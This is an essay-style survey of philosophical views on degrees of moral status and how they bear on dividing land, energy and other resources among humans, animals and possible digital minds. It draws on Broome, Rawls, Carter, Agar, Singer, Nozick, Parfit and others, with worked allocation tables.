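# Degrees of Moral Status and the Division of Resources

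## What moral status, moral weight and a share of resources are

Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being counts morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog counts for something and a human counts for more. Philosophers disagree about whether humans do count for more and, if so, why. This disagreement matters in practice when resources are scarce. Land that feeds people could support wild animals instead, and money that builds a hospital could improve the lives of farmed hens. Electricity may one day sustain digital minds, which are computer systems with experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether such systems will exist, but we can still ask what humans and animals would owe them, or what they would owe us, if they did.

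### Standing, status, capacity and weight

A being has moral standing if it counts morally at all, for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who kicks a parked car may wrong its owner but not the car. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. Suppose a mouse and a woman each have an hour-long headache, and the headaches are equally painful. Both headaches matter because both beings have standing, but whether the woman's matters more is a question about moral status.

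Writers use "moral status" and "moral standing" differently. *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as synonyms. Kagan has to distinguish them in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* because he holds that animals have standing but count for less than people. Timmer points out that a being can count for less either because the reasons to protect its interests are weaker or because fewer of its interests call for protection. On a view of the second kind, there might be a moral presumption against hurting a chicken but none against killing it painlessly.

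Capacity for welfare is a separate concept. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being, whether that consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. A being's welfare range is the difference between the worst and the best welfare it can have, and its size depends on whether it is measured at a moment or over a lifetime. A tortoise whose range at any moment is half as wide as a human's, but who lives twice as long, could have an equally wide lifetime range.

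People often mistake a difference in capacity for a difference in status. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, for quite different reasons, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. On their views, we have much more reason to save a person's life than a rabbit's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this alone is no evidence that the rabbit has a lower status, because the stronger reason comes from the person having more to lose.

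Moral weight is how much a being's interests count in total, given its capacity for welfare and, if status has degrees, its status. Suppose a mouse's welfare range is a tenth of a human's and each unit of mouse welfare counts half as much as a unit of human welfare. If status works as a multiplier, the mouse's moral weight is a twentieth of the human's. Someone who thinks mice and humans have the same status would put the weight at a tenth. These figures are for comparing whole lives or kinds of being. Once someone has measured how bad a particular pain is, multiplying by the welfare range would count the same fact twice.

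### From a status to a share

Knowing everyone's moral status does not settle who should get what. Kagan makes this point about unitarianism, his name for the view that there is only one moral status, so that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. One unitarian might be a utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting that of animals too. Another might believe that harming the innocent, including innocent animals, is wrong even when the results would be better overall. They agree about status but would run a farm or a treasury quite differently. People who believe in degrees of status can disagree in the same way.

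Moral status usually affects a candidate's share of resources through the claims she has. The philosopher John Broome based a theory of fairness on claims, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives a careful account of it. For Broome, a claim is a duty that someone owes to the candidate herself to let her have a good. Many reasons for giving someone a good are not claims. If I need an onion for dinner, a neighbour I have helped may owe me one, but the rest of the street does not. Claims can come from needs, property rights and debts of gratitude, among other sources, so two people of equal status may have very unequal claims to the same thing.

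Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people who worked equally hard to produce something should each get half of it, and if one of them did more, she should get more. Someone with a weak claim should still get something. When the good cannot be divided, Broome suggests a lottery with the chances weighted by strength of claim. Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger. Hooker thinks it entirely fair to give the medicine to the dying person, rather than give the other person a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery when claims are this unequal, because even the small chance of the wrong outcome carries too much unfairness. Energy and land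 are easier cases than medicine because they can be divided, so someone with a small claim can get a small share without putting the larger claim at risk.

Proportionality still has limits. Fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative, so if everyone has an equal claim and everyone gets nothing, the result is perfectly fair. Broome therefore adds a separate requirement that people's claims should, other things being equal, be satisfied. *On Fairness and Claims* raises the deeper difficulty that a rule for satisfying claims cannot guide anyone in assigning the claims themselves, or in distributing goods that nobody is owed. A star system that no one has reached looks like a good of that kind, so one would have to argue that somebody has a claim to it before applying Broome's rule.

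Status may also decide who takes part in the division at all. Ordinary adult humans have the highest degree of status, which some philosophers call full moral status, and these philosophers hold that it includes a strong reason to treat the being who has it fairly. On that view, a farmer who feeds his cows better than his chickens is not being unfair to the chickens, though he may be foolish or unkind.

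### One resource, two beings, four divisions

People divide land, money, energy or, some day, star systems, but most moral theories care about what those resources do for the beings who get them. Dworkin (1981) observed in *What Is Equality?* that people with equal incomes will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives, and that people made equal in satisfaction will differ in income. Resource efficiency is the amount of welfare a being gains from one unit of resources, and it is distinct from welfare range. An animal that has a narrow welfare range and needs few resources can be very efficient until it reaches the top of its range, after which more resources don't improve its welfare.

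In a simple example, 1,000 units of energy can be divided between a human and a digital mind. The human gains 1 unit of welfare from each unit of energy and the digital mind gains 1,000. Neither has any welfare without energy, and the last unit does each of them as much good as the first.

| Rule | Human's energy | Digital mind's energy | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
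| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Shares proportional to efficiency | about 1 | about 999 | about 1 | about 999,000 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Equal welfare | about 999 | about 1 | about 999 | about 999 |

The proportional rule divides the energy into 1,001 parts and gives the human one. Equalising welfare reverses the proportion and gives her 1,000 parts, because she needs 1,000 times as much energy to reach the same level. The rules in the first and last rows are both egalitarian, but the human's share is about twice as large under equal welfare as under equal shares. Equal shares produce about half of the greatest possible total welfare, while equal welfare produces about 0.2 per cent of it.

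Someone who thinks the human and the digital mind have exactly equal moral status could defend any of the four rows in the table. A modest difference in status would do little to protect the human under the third rule. Even if the digital mind's welfare counted for only a hundredth as much as hers, each unit of energy would still produce ten times as much weighted welfare if it went to the digital mind.

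The problem is older than digital minds. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, posed it about a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility as he does from any given income. Maximising total utility gives the pleasure-wizard more, so the disabled person has less income and also benefits less from what he has. Equalising utility gives the disabled person more. John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst off but measures advantage in goods such as income and opportunities, gives him neither more nor less on account of his disability. Sen found all three inadequate. Against Rawls, he argued that advantage is a relation between people and goods, so looking only at the goods misses what a disability does to a person's life. He also noted that the conflict depends on people being different. If everyone got the same utility from the same income, maximising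 the total would also equalise utility. A gap of a thousand to one makes the conflict much more severe.

Sen assumed, as economists usually do, that each extra slice of cake adds less than the one before. The table assumes that it adds the same, and this is why the human gets literally nothing under the third rule. Suppose instead that the human's welfare rises with the logarithm of her share *h*, and the digital mind's with 1,000 times the logarithm of its share *m*. Total welfare is greatest when one more unit would add the same amount to either, which means

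1/*h* = 1,000/*m*, so *m* = 1,000*h*.

The human then gets only about 1 unit, the same as under the proportional rule. A ceiling on the digital mind's welfare would help her far more. If the digital mind reached the top of its range after 100 units, the other 900 would go to the human even under the maximising rule. So the third row depends on an assumption about what minds could be like, as well as on a moral principle.

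### Why the question has become pressing

For most of history, only humans could press a claim to resources, and the resources in dispute were on Earth. Both may soon change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very rapid progress in AI could force on the world, discusses these changes. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are far more abundant on asteroids and other planets. Beyond the solar system, the paper estimates that probes could in principle reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with about 100 billion stars. Almost none of this has an owner. The paper also argues that a settled star system would probably be easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. If so, the first division might be permanent, and people would have to decide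 on its principles beforehand. The argument about defence is speculative, unlike the amount of unclaimed matter and energy.

The other change is in who might ask for a share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, without assuming that the digital minds are happier than people.

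Copying could have the same effect even without any difference in efficiency. If the digital mind in the example made 999 copies of itself, and each copy counted as a separate being, equal shares for all 1,001 minds would leave the human with about 1 unit of energy instead of 500. Voting raises the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a rule of one vote for each running AI would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

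### The main positions

On status there are three broad families of view:

- On the threshold view, every being above some level of capacity has the same moral status, however far above it lies.
- Unitarians go further and hold that there is only one status, which belongs to every being with moral standing.
- Believers in hierarchy hold that status comes in degrees or levels, so that equal amounts of welfare can count unequally.

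*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, describes several views that mix these families. Tom Regan gives the same status to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future, and he includes many animals. McMahan has considered a view on which status rises with psychological capacity up to a threshold, where it becomes full. The chapter also allows for beings with a higher status than humans, which Shulman and Bostrom call "super-patients". A super-patient's welfare would count for more than a human's even if the super-patient were not efficient at turning resources into welfare.

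The rules for dividing things up make a separate list:

- Utilitarians want resources to go wherever they produce the most welfare.
- Egalitarians want equality, but some of them mean equal resources and others equal welfare.
- Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which pulls towards the being with less welfare without requiring that everyone end up level.
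- Broome's proportional rule makes shares follow the strength of claims.
- Some philosophers defend a special share for humans, on the ground that a community may favour its own members.

Most of these rules are compatible with more than one view of moral status. Singer combines equal consideration for all interests with utilitarianism, and Kagan explores how equality and priority would work if animals counted for less than people.

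## Equal shares for everyone above a threshold

Adults differ greatly in intelligence, self-control and sympathy, but hardly anyone in a liberal society now thinks that a brilliant surgeon matters more morally than a forgetful shop assistant. On threshold views, this judgement is correct because once someone has enough of the relevant capacity, having more does not raise her moral status.

The alternative, grading people's status by their capacities, has an ugly history. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* notes that Aristotle defended slavery on the ground that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and look ahead, and that apologists for slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often appealed to unsupported racial theories. Their factual claims were false, and one can answer them by showing this. But if that were the only answer, equality would depend on what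 future measurements of people's capacities showed, because some people do deliberate better than others. On a threshold view, such ordinary differences don't affect anyone's status.

### Points inside a circle

It is hard to say what all these different people have equally. Rawls's answer was a "range property", such as being inside a circle. Some points in a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it, because a point has this property completely whenever its position falls within certain limits. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, quotes the passage and adds everyday parallels. Someone who lives a mile from the border is as much a resident of the country as someone who lives in the middle of it, and citizens have one vote each although some vote more wisely.

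For Rawls, the underlying quantities are two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, that is, to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what makes one's life worth living. People have these powers to different degrees, but everyone who has enough of both to cooperate with others over a lifetime is equally a person.

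The circle example shows that equality is consistent with variation, but not why we should care whether a point is inside the circle rather than how far it is from the centre. In archery, for example, distance from the centre matters a lot. With residence, we have a reason to ignore distance, because a country's laws bind everyone who lives there equally, however far they live from the border. A threshold view of moral status needs a similar reason to ignore differences above the threshold.

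### Respect without ranking

Ian Carter thinks respect is the reason to give everyone above the threshold equal shares. *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter 2011) argues that respecting persons means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. Suppose a tax office gave larger allowances to people who did well on a test of practical reasoning. Even if the test were perfectly accurate, the people who did badly would have a complaint, because the state should not have graded them in that way.

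In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter says that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying that the capacities beneath it vary. He also holds that societies do and should construct a person's status, and that they should tie it to the range property and not directly to the capacities. If he is right, people's equality lies in how we have good reason to treat them, not in their brains.

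Christopher Nathan objected that people assess each other's abilities all the time, as when teachers mark essays or employers check that a pilot can fly. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, offers two versions of the view that would meet this objection, and both would let teachers mark essays. In the first, only the state owes its citizens opacity. In the second, individuals must also refrain from judging each other's basic capacities for agency, and the state must refrain from judging certain further capacities too.

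Carter thinks opacity also rules out several of the things that egalitarians have proposed that a state equalise. To give everyone equal welfare, or to give more to the people who use resources most efficiently, officials would have to find out how well each person turns income into a good life. That depends partly on how well she plans and chooses, and respecting opacity means not grading her on this. To give equal shares of resources, officials need only count persons. The argument has less force against asking who is in pain or who needs a wheelchair, since officials can find this out without grading anyone as an agent.

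The threshold raises a further problem, because someone has to examine a being's capacities to find out whether it is a person at all. We presume that human adults are persons, but we could not presume this of a new kind of being, and a test good enough to tell who passes would probably produce a score as well. A defender of opacity would have to keep the list of who passed and discard the scores. This is possible, but it takes some self-discipline, and it presupposes that we already know where the pass mark should be.

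### Is personhood a ceiling?

Allen Buchanan doubts that human equality is compatible with a higher moral status for some other being. Agar (2012) sets out Buchanan's case in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* before attacking it. Buchanan assumes that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status, which he calls the moral equality assumption. On the Kantian account he favours, the relevant characteristic is the capacity for practical reasoning, or for holding others to account and answering to them in turn. If genetic engineering or computer implants greatly increased this capacity, Buchanan says, the result would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. The same reasoning would apply to an artificial mind that reasoned better than any human.

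The idea is attractive because accountability seems to be something one either has or lacks. If we can reason with someone, we owe her reasons, and it is hard to see what more we would owe her if she were ten times better at following them. Buchanan does not claim to have proved a higher status impossible, and he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". But he thinks anyone who believes in a higher status should say what would qualify a being for it, and nobody has done so.

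Agar's first reply uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. A *strong* threshold is a point beyond which no improvement in the relevant capacities affects status. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes in a language school. Students who vary a good deal can belong in the same intermediate Spanish class, but a student who improved enough would move up. If all the variation among human persons counts as moderate, a weak threshold explains human equality as well as a strong one does, so we cannot tell from human equality whether there is a higher class of moral status.

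Another obstacle is that persons are supposed to be inviolable already, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people think it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor destroying a town, so persons are not absolutely inviolable. A being of higher status would be more inviolable than a person. It might be right to sacrifice one person to save some very large number of others, but wrong to sacrifice the higher being to save the same number.

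This does not answer Buchanan's challenge to say what would earn a moral status higher than ours. Agar replies that we should not expect to know. He argues that if a status depends on a cognitive capacity, only beings with that capacity can properly understand its criteria. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem could reproduce the main steps of the proof. Similarly, if we understood the reasoning that distinguishes these "post-persons", we could do some of it, and would then be post-persons ourselves, though not very capable ones. Agar suggests deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do, and predicts that they would recognise a status above ours. He says we already know of three levels: rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Because practical reasoning can improve without limit, he argues, it would be surprising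 if there were no level above ours.

This induction is weak. One of the three levels is zero, and unitarians deny that the other two differ. More importantly, each higher level brings something new. Sheep have feelings, which rocks lack, and people can also answer for what they do. The possibility of better reasoning is no evidence that another change of that sort lies ahead. Agar himself accepts that our inability to describe a higher status is compatible with there being none. Weak thresholds therefore make a higher status possible, but Buchanan can still say that we have little reason to believe in one.

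If post-persons had a higher moral status than ordinary persons, ordinary persons might lose a good deal. Agar thinks they would be last in line for any benefits. We use rhesus monkeys in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the resulting treatment. Nor would we use new building techniques to make stimulating homes for sheep before housing needy people. By analogy, post-persons might be justified in helping ordinary persons only after meeting all their own needs. Those needs could be vast. Agar mentions Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will one day use all matter and energy for thinking.

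Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas accepts that they are possible but disputes that conclusion. Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards ordinary humans, since post-persons would only be treating us as morality requires. Agar replies that justice puts the worst off first, and that we would be the worst off in a mixed society. That is a reason not to create post-persons, but it would be an odd principle for dividing resources once they existed, because it would put ordinary persons at the front of Agar's queue.

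### A threshold at sentience

Buchanan's ceiling protects persons but not pigs. Alasdair Cochrane puts the threshold much lower, at sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. His theory gives every sentient being equal moral worth, including infants and severely disabled adults, without making a special exception for them. He also thinks it avoids the problem with range properties. He argues that moral agency comes in degrees, so it is unclear why worth that depends on it should not also come in degrees. Having interests, by contrast, is "binary" because a being either has some or has none, even though interests vary in kind, number and strength.

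Zuolo thinks the difference is an illusion. He starts from three standard complaints about range properties:

- The line is arbitrary, because beings just above it and just below it are nearly identical but receive very different treatment.
- Capacities go on varying above the line, and it is unclear why we should ignore this.
- Equality for those inside comes at the price of excluding everyone else.

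Zuolo argues that all three complaints also apply to sentience. Whether an animal has interests depends on things like its nervous system, its memory and its capacity for pain, and these come in degrees. Someone has to decide how much of them is enough, just as Rawls had to decide how much of a sense of justice is enough. We can also say that a being with more, stronger and more complex interests has interests to a greater degree than another. Zuolo concludes that Cochrane cannot use the complaints against personhood and then exempt sentience. He does not regard them as necessarily fatal to range properties.

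Rainer Ebert, whom Zuolo also criticises, would reply that consciousness has a sharp edge. Either there is something it is like to be a certain animal or there is not, even if the brain processes behind it vary smoothly. He may be right, and if so the line at sentience is less arbitrary than the line at personhood. But this answers only the first complaint. Being inside a circle is also all or nothing, and a sharp edge determines which beings are inside without explaining why the differences among them should not matter.

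Those differences are large. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez describes a bottlenose dolphin called Natua, who earned food by telling high-pitched sounds from low ones. He hesitated as the sounds became harder to tell apart, and when the experimenters gave him a button for skipping trials, he used it on the hard ones. This suggests that he was aware of his own uncertainty. Great apes keep track of favours and grudges and can suffer lasting trauma, while chuckwalla lizards interact little except to mate. Valadez asks why richer forms of sentience should not bring greater moral worth if sentience is the basis of that worth. He recommends several levels of moral status for animals, but bases them on vulnerability and developmental needs rather than greater worth. Cochrane could accept much of this, since he already allows that different interests call for different treatment.

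Tom Regan set the threshold at being the subject of a life. Zuolo objects that this excludes most animals. Regan still extended protection to many of them, but as a precaution rather than on the grounds that they have equal status.

### AI systems as persons

A threshold at personhood excludes almost all animals, but it might include machines that feel nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that, on Rawls's account, the moral status of AI systems need not depend on sentience, although philosophers have mostly assumed that it does. Rawls drew a good deal on Kant, who based the dignity of persons on their rational autonomy, and he defined his two moral powers without mentioning feelings. A system would have both powers if it could understand fair terms of cooperation, reliably act on them, and form and revise its own view of what is worth pursuing. It would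 not need superhuman intelligence, because ordinary people are persons without it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's AI systems qualify, and they think someone would probably have to build the powers into future systems on purpose. The powers also have to last. A language model that ran for a few minutes could in principle be sentient for those minutes, but a person has to keep commitments and pursue aims over time, so an artificial person would need memory and stable dispositions.

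Someone who finds this conclusion absurd could add sentience to the requirements. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that Rawls designed his conception of the person for citizens who disagree deeply about religion and metaphysics, and these citizens will also keep disagreeing about whether a machine can be conscious. Two other options are to abandon Rawls's conception, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think would be a loss to liberalism, or to keep it and give artificial persons the same rights as humans. They tentatively prefer to count such systems as persons and work out anew what humans and artificial persons would owe each other. Identical treatment might make little sense, because artificial persons could differ from us in what counts as the same individual, what they need to continue existing and why they cooperate.

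The most awkward case for the division of resources is a person with no welfare. On most accounts of welfare, nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, though some philosophers disagree. If those accounts are right, a rule that equalises or maximises welfare gives such a being nothing for its own sake, while equal shares of resources would give it as much as anyone else.

### From equal status to equal shares

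Left-libertarians argue most directly from equal status to equal shares. They hold that each person owns herself and, roughly, what she makes, but that nobody made the land, the oil or the sunlight. Hillel Steiner concludes that each person has a right to an equal share of natural resources. Because the world can't be cut into equally good pieces, he divides its value. Each site's holder pays a global fund what the site would be worth without improvements, and the fund pays everyone the same amount. Suppose one person holds a site worth 60, another holds one worth 30, and a third holds none. The fund takes in 90 and pays each of them 30, so the first person loses 30 overall, the second breaks even, and the third gains 30.

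Equal status alone does not imply equal shares. Robert Nozick, a right-libertarian, let people appropriate unowned things as long as nobody ended up worse off than if the things had stayed unowned. His rule applies to everyone alike, so he could say that it also respects equal status, yet it might let one early arrival take most of a planet. Steiner needs the further premise that everyone starts with a claim on what nobody made. This premise is plausible because arriving first is mostly luck and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Someone who doubts that people have any claim on distant stars would still reject it.

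The division then depends heavily on where the threshold lies. Suppose 900 hectares of unowned land will be divided equally among everyone above the threshold, and the candidates are a human, eight sheep and a digital mind that can keep agreements but has no feelings.

| Threshold | Human | Digital mind | Each sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Sentience | 100 | 0 | 100 |

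Steiner would be in the first row. He believes that only beings who can choose to enforce or waive a right can have one. This excludes sheep and, notoriously, young children, but would presumably include the digital mind and any copies of it.

Cochrane would not be in the second row, despite his belief in equal worth, because a sheep has an interest in grass and company but not in owning 100 hectares. Dworkin drew the general distinction between equal treatment, which is receiving the same portion as everyone else, and treatment as an equal, which is receiving the same concern and respect. If a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other only uncomfortable, tossing a coin to decide who gets it does not show them equal concern.

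Dworkin proposed giving people equal budgets rather than equal portions of each resource. He imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on it. At the end each person has a different bundle, but nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to her own. If a human wanted only the farmland on such an island and a digital mind wanted only the hydroelectric dam, giving each of them half of both would suit neither. The auction would give each of them all of what it wanted. This is probably the best version of equal shares for very different kinds of mind, but it doesn't work for animals such as sheep, which cannot bid.

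### Why should a varying capacity give an unvarying status?

On a threshold view, moral status jumps at a certain level of mental capacity and is equal for everyone above it. People who object to threshold views often attack the jump and the equality together, but one can defend either without the other.

The cliff is hard to defend. Agar imagines giving a sheep computer implants until it reasons as well as a human. In the example above, with the threshold at personhood, the sheep would start with no land and end with 300 hectares, since there would now be three persons. A tiny improvement at some point would have gained it all 300. We accept cliffs in the law because they are convenient and usually do little harm. A citizen who is a day too young to vote will be old enough tomorrow, whereas an ordinary sheep will be below the threshold all its life. A threshold theorist could instead let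 status rise gradually up to the level of personhood, as McMahan has suggested, which is consistent with Carter's and Buchanan's arguments.

The plateau is easier to defend, though it can look just as strange. A being at the threshold loses a great deal if its capacity falls slightly, but gains nothing however much its capacity rises. Rawls's circle shows only that this is coherent. Accountability justifies it for entitlements that we either grant or withhold, such as a vote or a hearing in court. Carter's opacity justifies it among citizens who have to live under common institutions. Both arguments are weaker for minds that differ from us as much as we differ from sheep, because everything we know about human equality is compatible with a weak threshold, which allows a further step in status above it.

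Giving everyone above the threshold an equal share needs less argument when the resources are unowned. On Steiner's view, a person has a claim to a share of a star because nobody made the star. Her capacities qualify her as a claimant, but her share is not a reward for them, so having more of them is no reason to give her a larger share. Someone who thinks a cleverer mind should have a larger share has to explain why, and could answer that it would get more good out of the star.

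## Equal weight for equal welfare, and resources where they do most good

That answer makes the cleverness incidental. If what counts is how much good the star does, a dull creature that would benefit more from it would have a better claim than a brilliant one. Utilitarians reason this way because they give equal weight to equal welfare, as unitarians do, and aim to produce as much welfare as possible.

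### One pair of scales

Peter Singer gave the idea of equal weight its best-known form in *Practical Ethics* (1979). His principle of equal consideration of interests is that we should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. If an act would affect only two people, and one would lose more than the other would gain, it is better not to do it, whichever of them we care about. Singer compares the principle to a pair of scales, which tip towards the heavier side no matter whose interests are on it.

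Singer doubts that all humans have any morally important property to the same degree, so he does not base equality on one. He imagines a society that gives everyone an intelligence test, lets those who score above 125 own slaves, and enslaves those who score below 100. Singer condemns the scheme because intelligence has nothing to do with many of the interests that slavery damages. People with low scores also want to avoid pain, look after their children and run their own lives, and the slaves lose far more than the owners gain.

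Differences in capacity still matter on this view, but only because they affect what each being can gain or lose. A slap that makes a baby cry will hardly bother a horse, which has thicker skin, so it is worse to slap the baby. But Singer thinks it would be just as wrong to hit the horse, perhaps with a stick, hard enough to cause it the same pain for no good reason. A more sophisticated mind often makes suffering worse. Someone dying of cancer usually suffers more than a mouse with the same disease, because she knows what is happening to her. But understanding can also reduce suffering. Soldiers can assure a prisoner of war that he won't be harmed and will be freed after the war, whereas a wild animal can't distinguish capture from an attempt to kill it.

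Giving equal weight to equal welfare often means dividing resources unequally. Singer imagines coming across two earthquake victims with only two shots of morphine left. One has a crushed leg and is in agony, and the other has a gashed thigh and is in slight pain. Equal treatment would mean one shot each, but even a second shot would relieve more pain for the victim with the crushed leg than a first shot would for the other, so he would give both to the victim in agony. Most egalitarians would accept this, since it brings the victims' levels of pain closer together.

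Singer then changes the injuries. One victim has already lost a leg and may lose a toe from her remaining foot, the other may lose a leg, and there are only enough supplies to treat one of them. The morphine went to the worse-off victim only because she had more to gain from it. Here the better-off victim has more to gain, since saving a leg does more good than saving a toe, so the supplies go to that victim even though this widens the gap between the two.

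The principle already has consequences for how we use land. According to Singer, fattening animals on grain returns only about a quarter of the grain's nutritional value as meat, and sometimes only a tenth. People in rich countries could eat well without the meat, so he weighs their enjoyment of its taste against an animal's whole life in a crowded shed. We can't compare a hen's suffering precisely with a diner's pleasure, but he thinks this case doesn't require a precise comparison.

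### A human, a mouse and a fire

A unitarian can save a woman rather than a mouse from a fire without giving her a higher status because, as with the person and the rabbit, she usually has more to lose. The reasons can also be indirect. After the earthquake, Singer might treat a doctor's pain first so that the doctor could help the other victims, though her pain would get no extra weight.

Kagan rejects unitarianism but grants that it is simple. If it is true, anyone who already has a satisfactory theory of what people owe each other can apply the same principles to animals.

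But a unitarian favors the human only to the extent that the human has more to lose. If the woman were certain to die within the hour anyway, a unitarian would have to compare that hour with the year or so the mouse had left, and might have to save the mouse. If the woman and the mouse were in equal pain and nothing else was at stake, it would not matter on this view which of them got the last painkiller. Someone who is sure that the human should come first even then thinks that something besides the difference in welfare counts in her favor.

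### When one recipient takes everything

A utilitarian with a fixed stock of resources can give each unit in turn to whoever would gain most from it, until nothing is left. The final division depends on how quickly each recipient's returns diminish. In Singer's example, an extra 50 grams of rice a day makes a great difference to someone living on 200 grams and hardly any to someone who has a kilo. Among people with similar needs, diminishing returns give a utilitarian reason to favour equal incomes, leaving aside the effect on people's incentive to work.

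The split may be less even between very different beings. Suppose there are 100 sacks of grain, and a human's gain falls steadily from 10 units of welfare for the first sack to nothing for the hundredth. A utilitarian would divide the sacks between the human and four possible rivals as follows.

| Rival's gain from its first sack | Rival's gain from its hundredth sack | Human's sacks | Rival's sacks |
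|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

In the top two rows, the rival's gains fall far enough for the human to compete, and the division settles where one more sack would do each of them the same good. She gets nothing from a rival whose gains stay at 20. She also gets nothing from the rival in the bottom row, although its gains fall by half, so diminishing returns do not guarantee her a share. If *u* is the human's welfare from grain and *v* is the rival's, the rival takes everything when

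*v*′(100) ≥ *u*′(0),

which means that the last sack does the rival at least as much good as the first sack would do the human. With food this is a hard condition to meet, because people starve without any. It is much easier to meet with things that humans can live without, such as a distant star.

The table leaves out how well off the rival was to begin with, because this doesn't affect the division.

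### Nozick's monster and Parfit's crowd

In 1974 Robert Nozick used such a recipient, the "utility monster", to object to utilitarianism. The monster gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought plainly unacceptable.

Derek Parfit replied ten years later that such a being is "a deep impossibility". A tiny part of what the monster consumes would greatly help billions of people on starvation rations. Parfit argued that giving everything to the monster would do more good only if its life were millions of times as good as the life of anyone we know. He could not imagine such a life, and he thought this weakened the example.

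Parfit is right that the utility monster's gain would have to be vast. If it eats eight billion dinners and benefits more from each than a starving person would, it must gain more in total than eight billion starving people would gain from a dinner each. But the monster need not have a wonderful life, because a being that started in terrible agony could gain that much and still end up worse off than we are.

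In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell defends utilitarianism with a thought experiment about suffering. He finds it plausible that there is a limit to how well a single life can go. It would seem foolish, for instance, to give up fifty guaranteed extra years of good life for an even chance of a hundred extra years or instant death, which suggests that a hundred years are not worth twice as much as fifty. Suffering has no such limit, so he imagines a being who cannot die and is in constant agony. The resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Utilitarianism implies that the being should get all of a large pile of resources that nobody owns yet, and Chappell finds this very plausible. He admits that it is much less obvious that we should hand over resources we already have if we would die as a result.

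Chappell's case shows that one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's combined. It helps less with a monster that was already comfortable. Chappell suggests that we may recoil from the comfortable monster because we fail to imagine it properly, or because we think benefits matter more when they go to the badly off. But anyone who holds this second view is a prioritarian, not a pure maximiser.

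Parfit described another utility monster, one that he said we can easily imagine. It is a huge population whose total welfare is large because it has so many members, though each has very little. A million people with a million units of welfare each have a trillion units between them. Two trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that such a huge, drab population would be better than the small, happy one.

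Adding people also avoids diminishing returns. One person soon has all the food she can use, but the next sack can go to a new person who is still hungry. As long as more people can be added, the gain from each sack need never fall, and the group can take everything even though each member has modest needs.

Utilitarians disagree about whether adding people does good. The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) distinguishes two views. On the "total" view, we should maximise utility even if that means creating sentient beings who would not otherwise have existed. On the "prior existence" view, we should maximise the utility only of those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide.

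### Feeding people or feeding mice

In 2024 the philosopher Gary O'Brien argued that animals turn Parfit's crowd into a practical possibility. He imagines a "population engineer" who wants the greatest total welfare, has no bias towards her own species and has one planet to work with. She needs to know each species' resource efficiency, which O'Brien calls its efficiency of welfare production. He compares humans with mice, because mice are small and nobody reasonably doubts that they have feelings. He doesn't claim that mice are the most efficient species.

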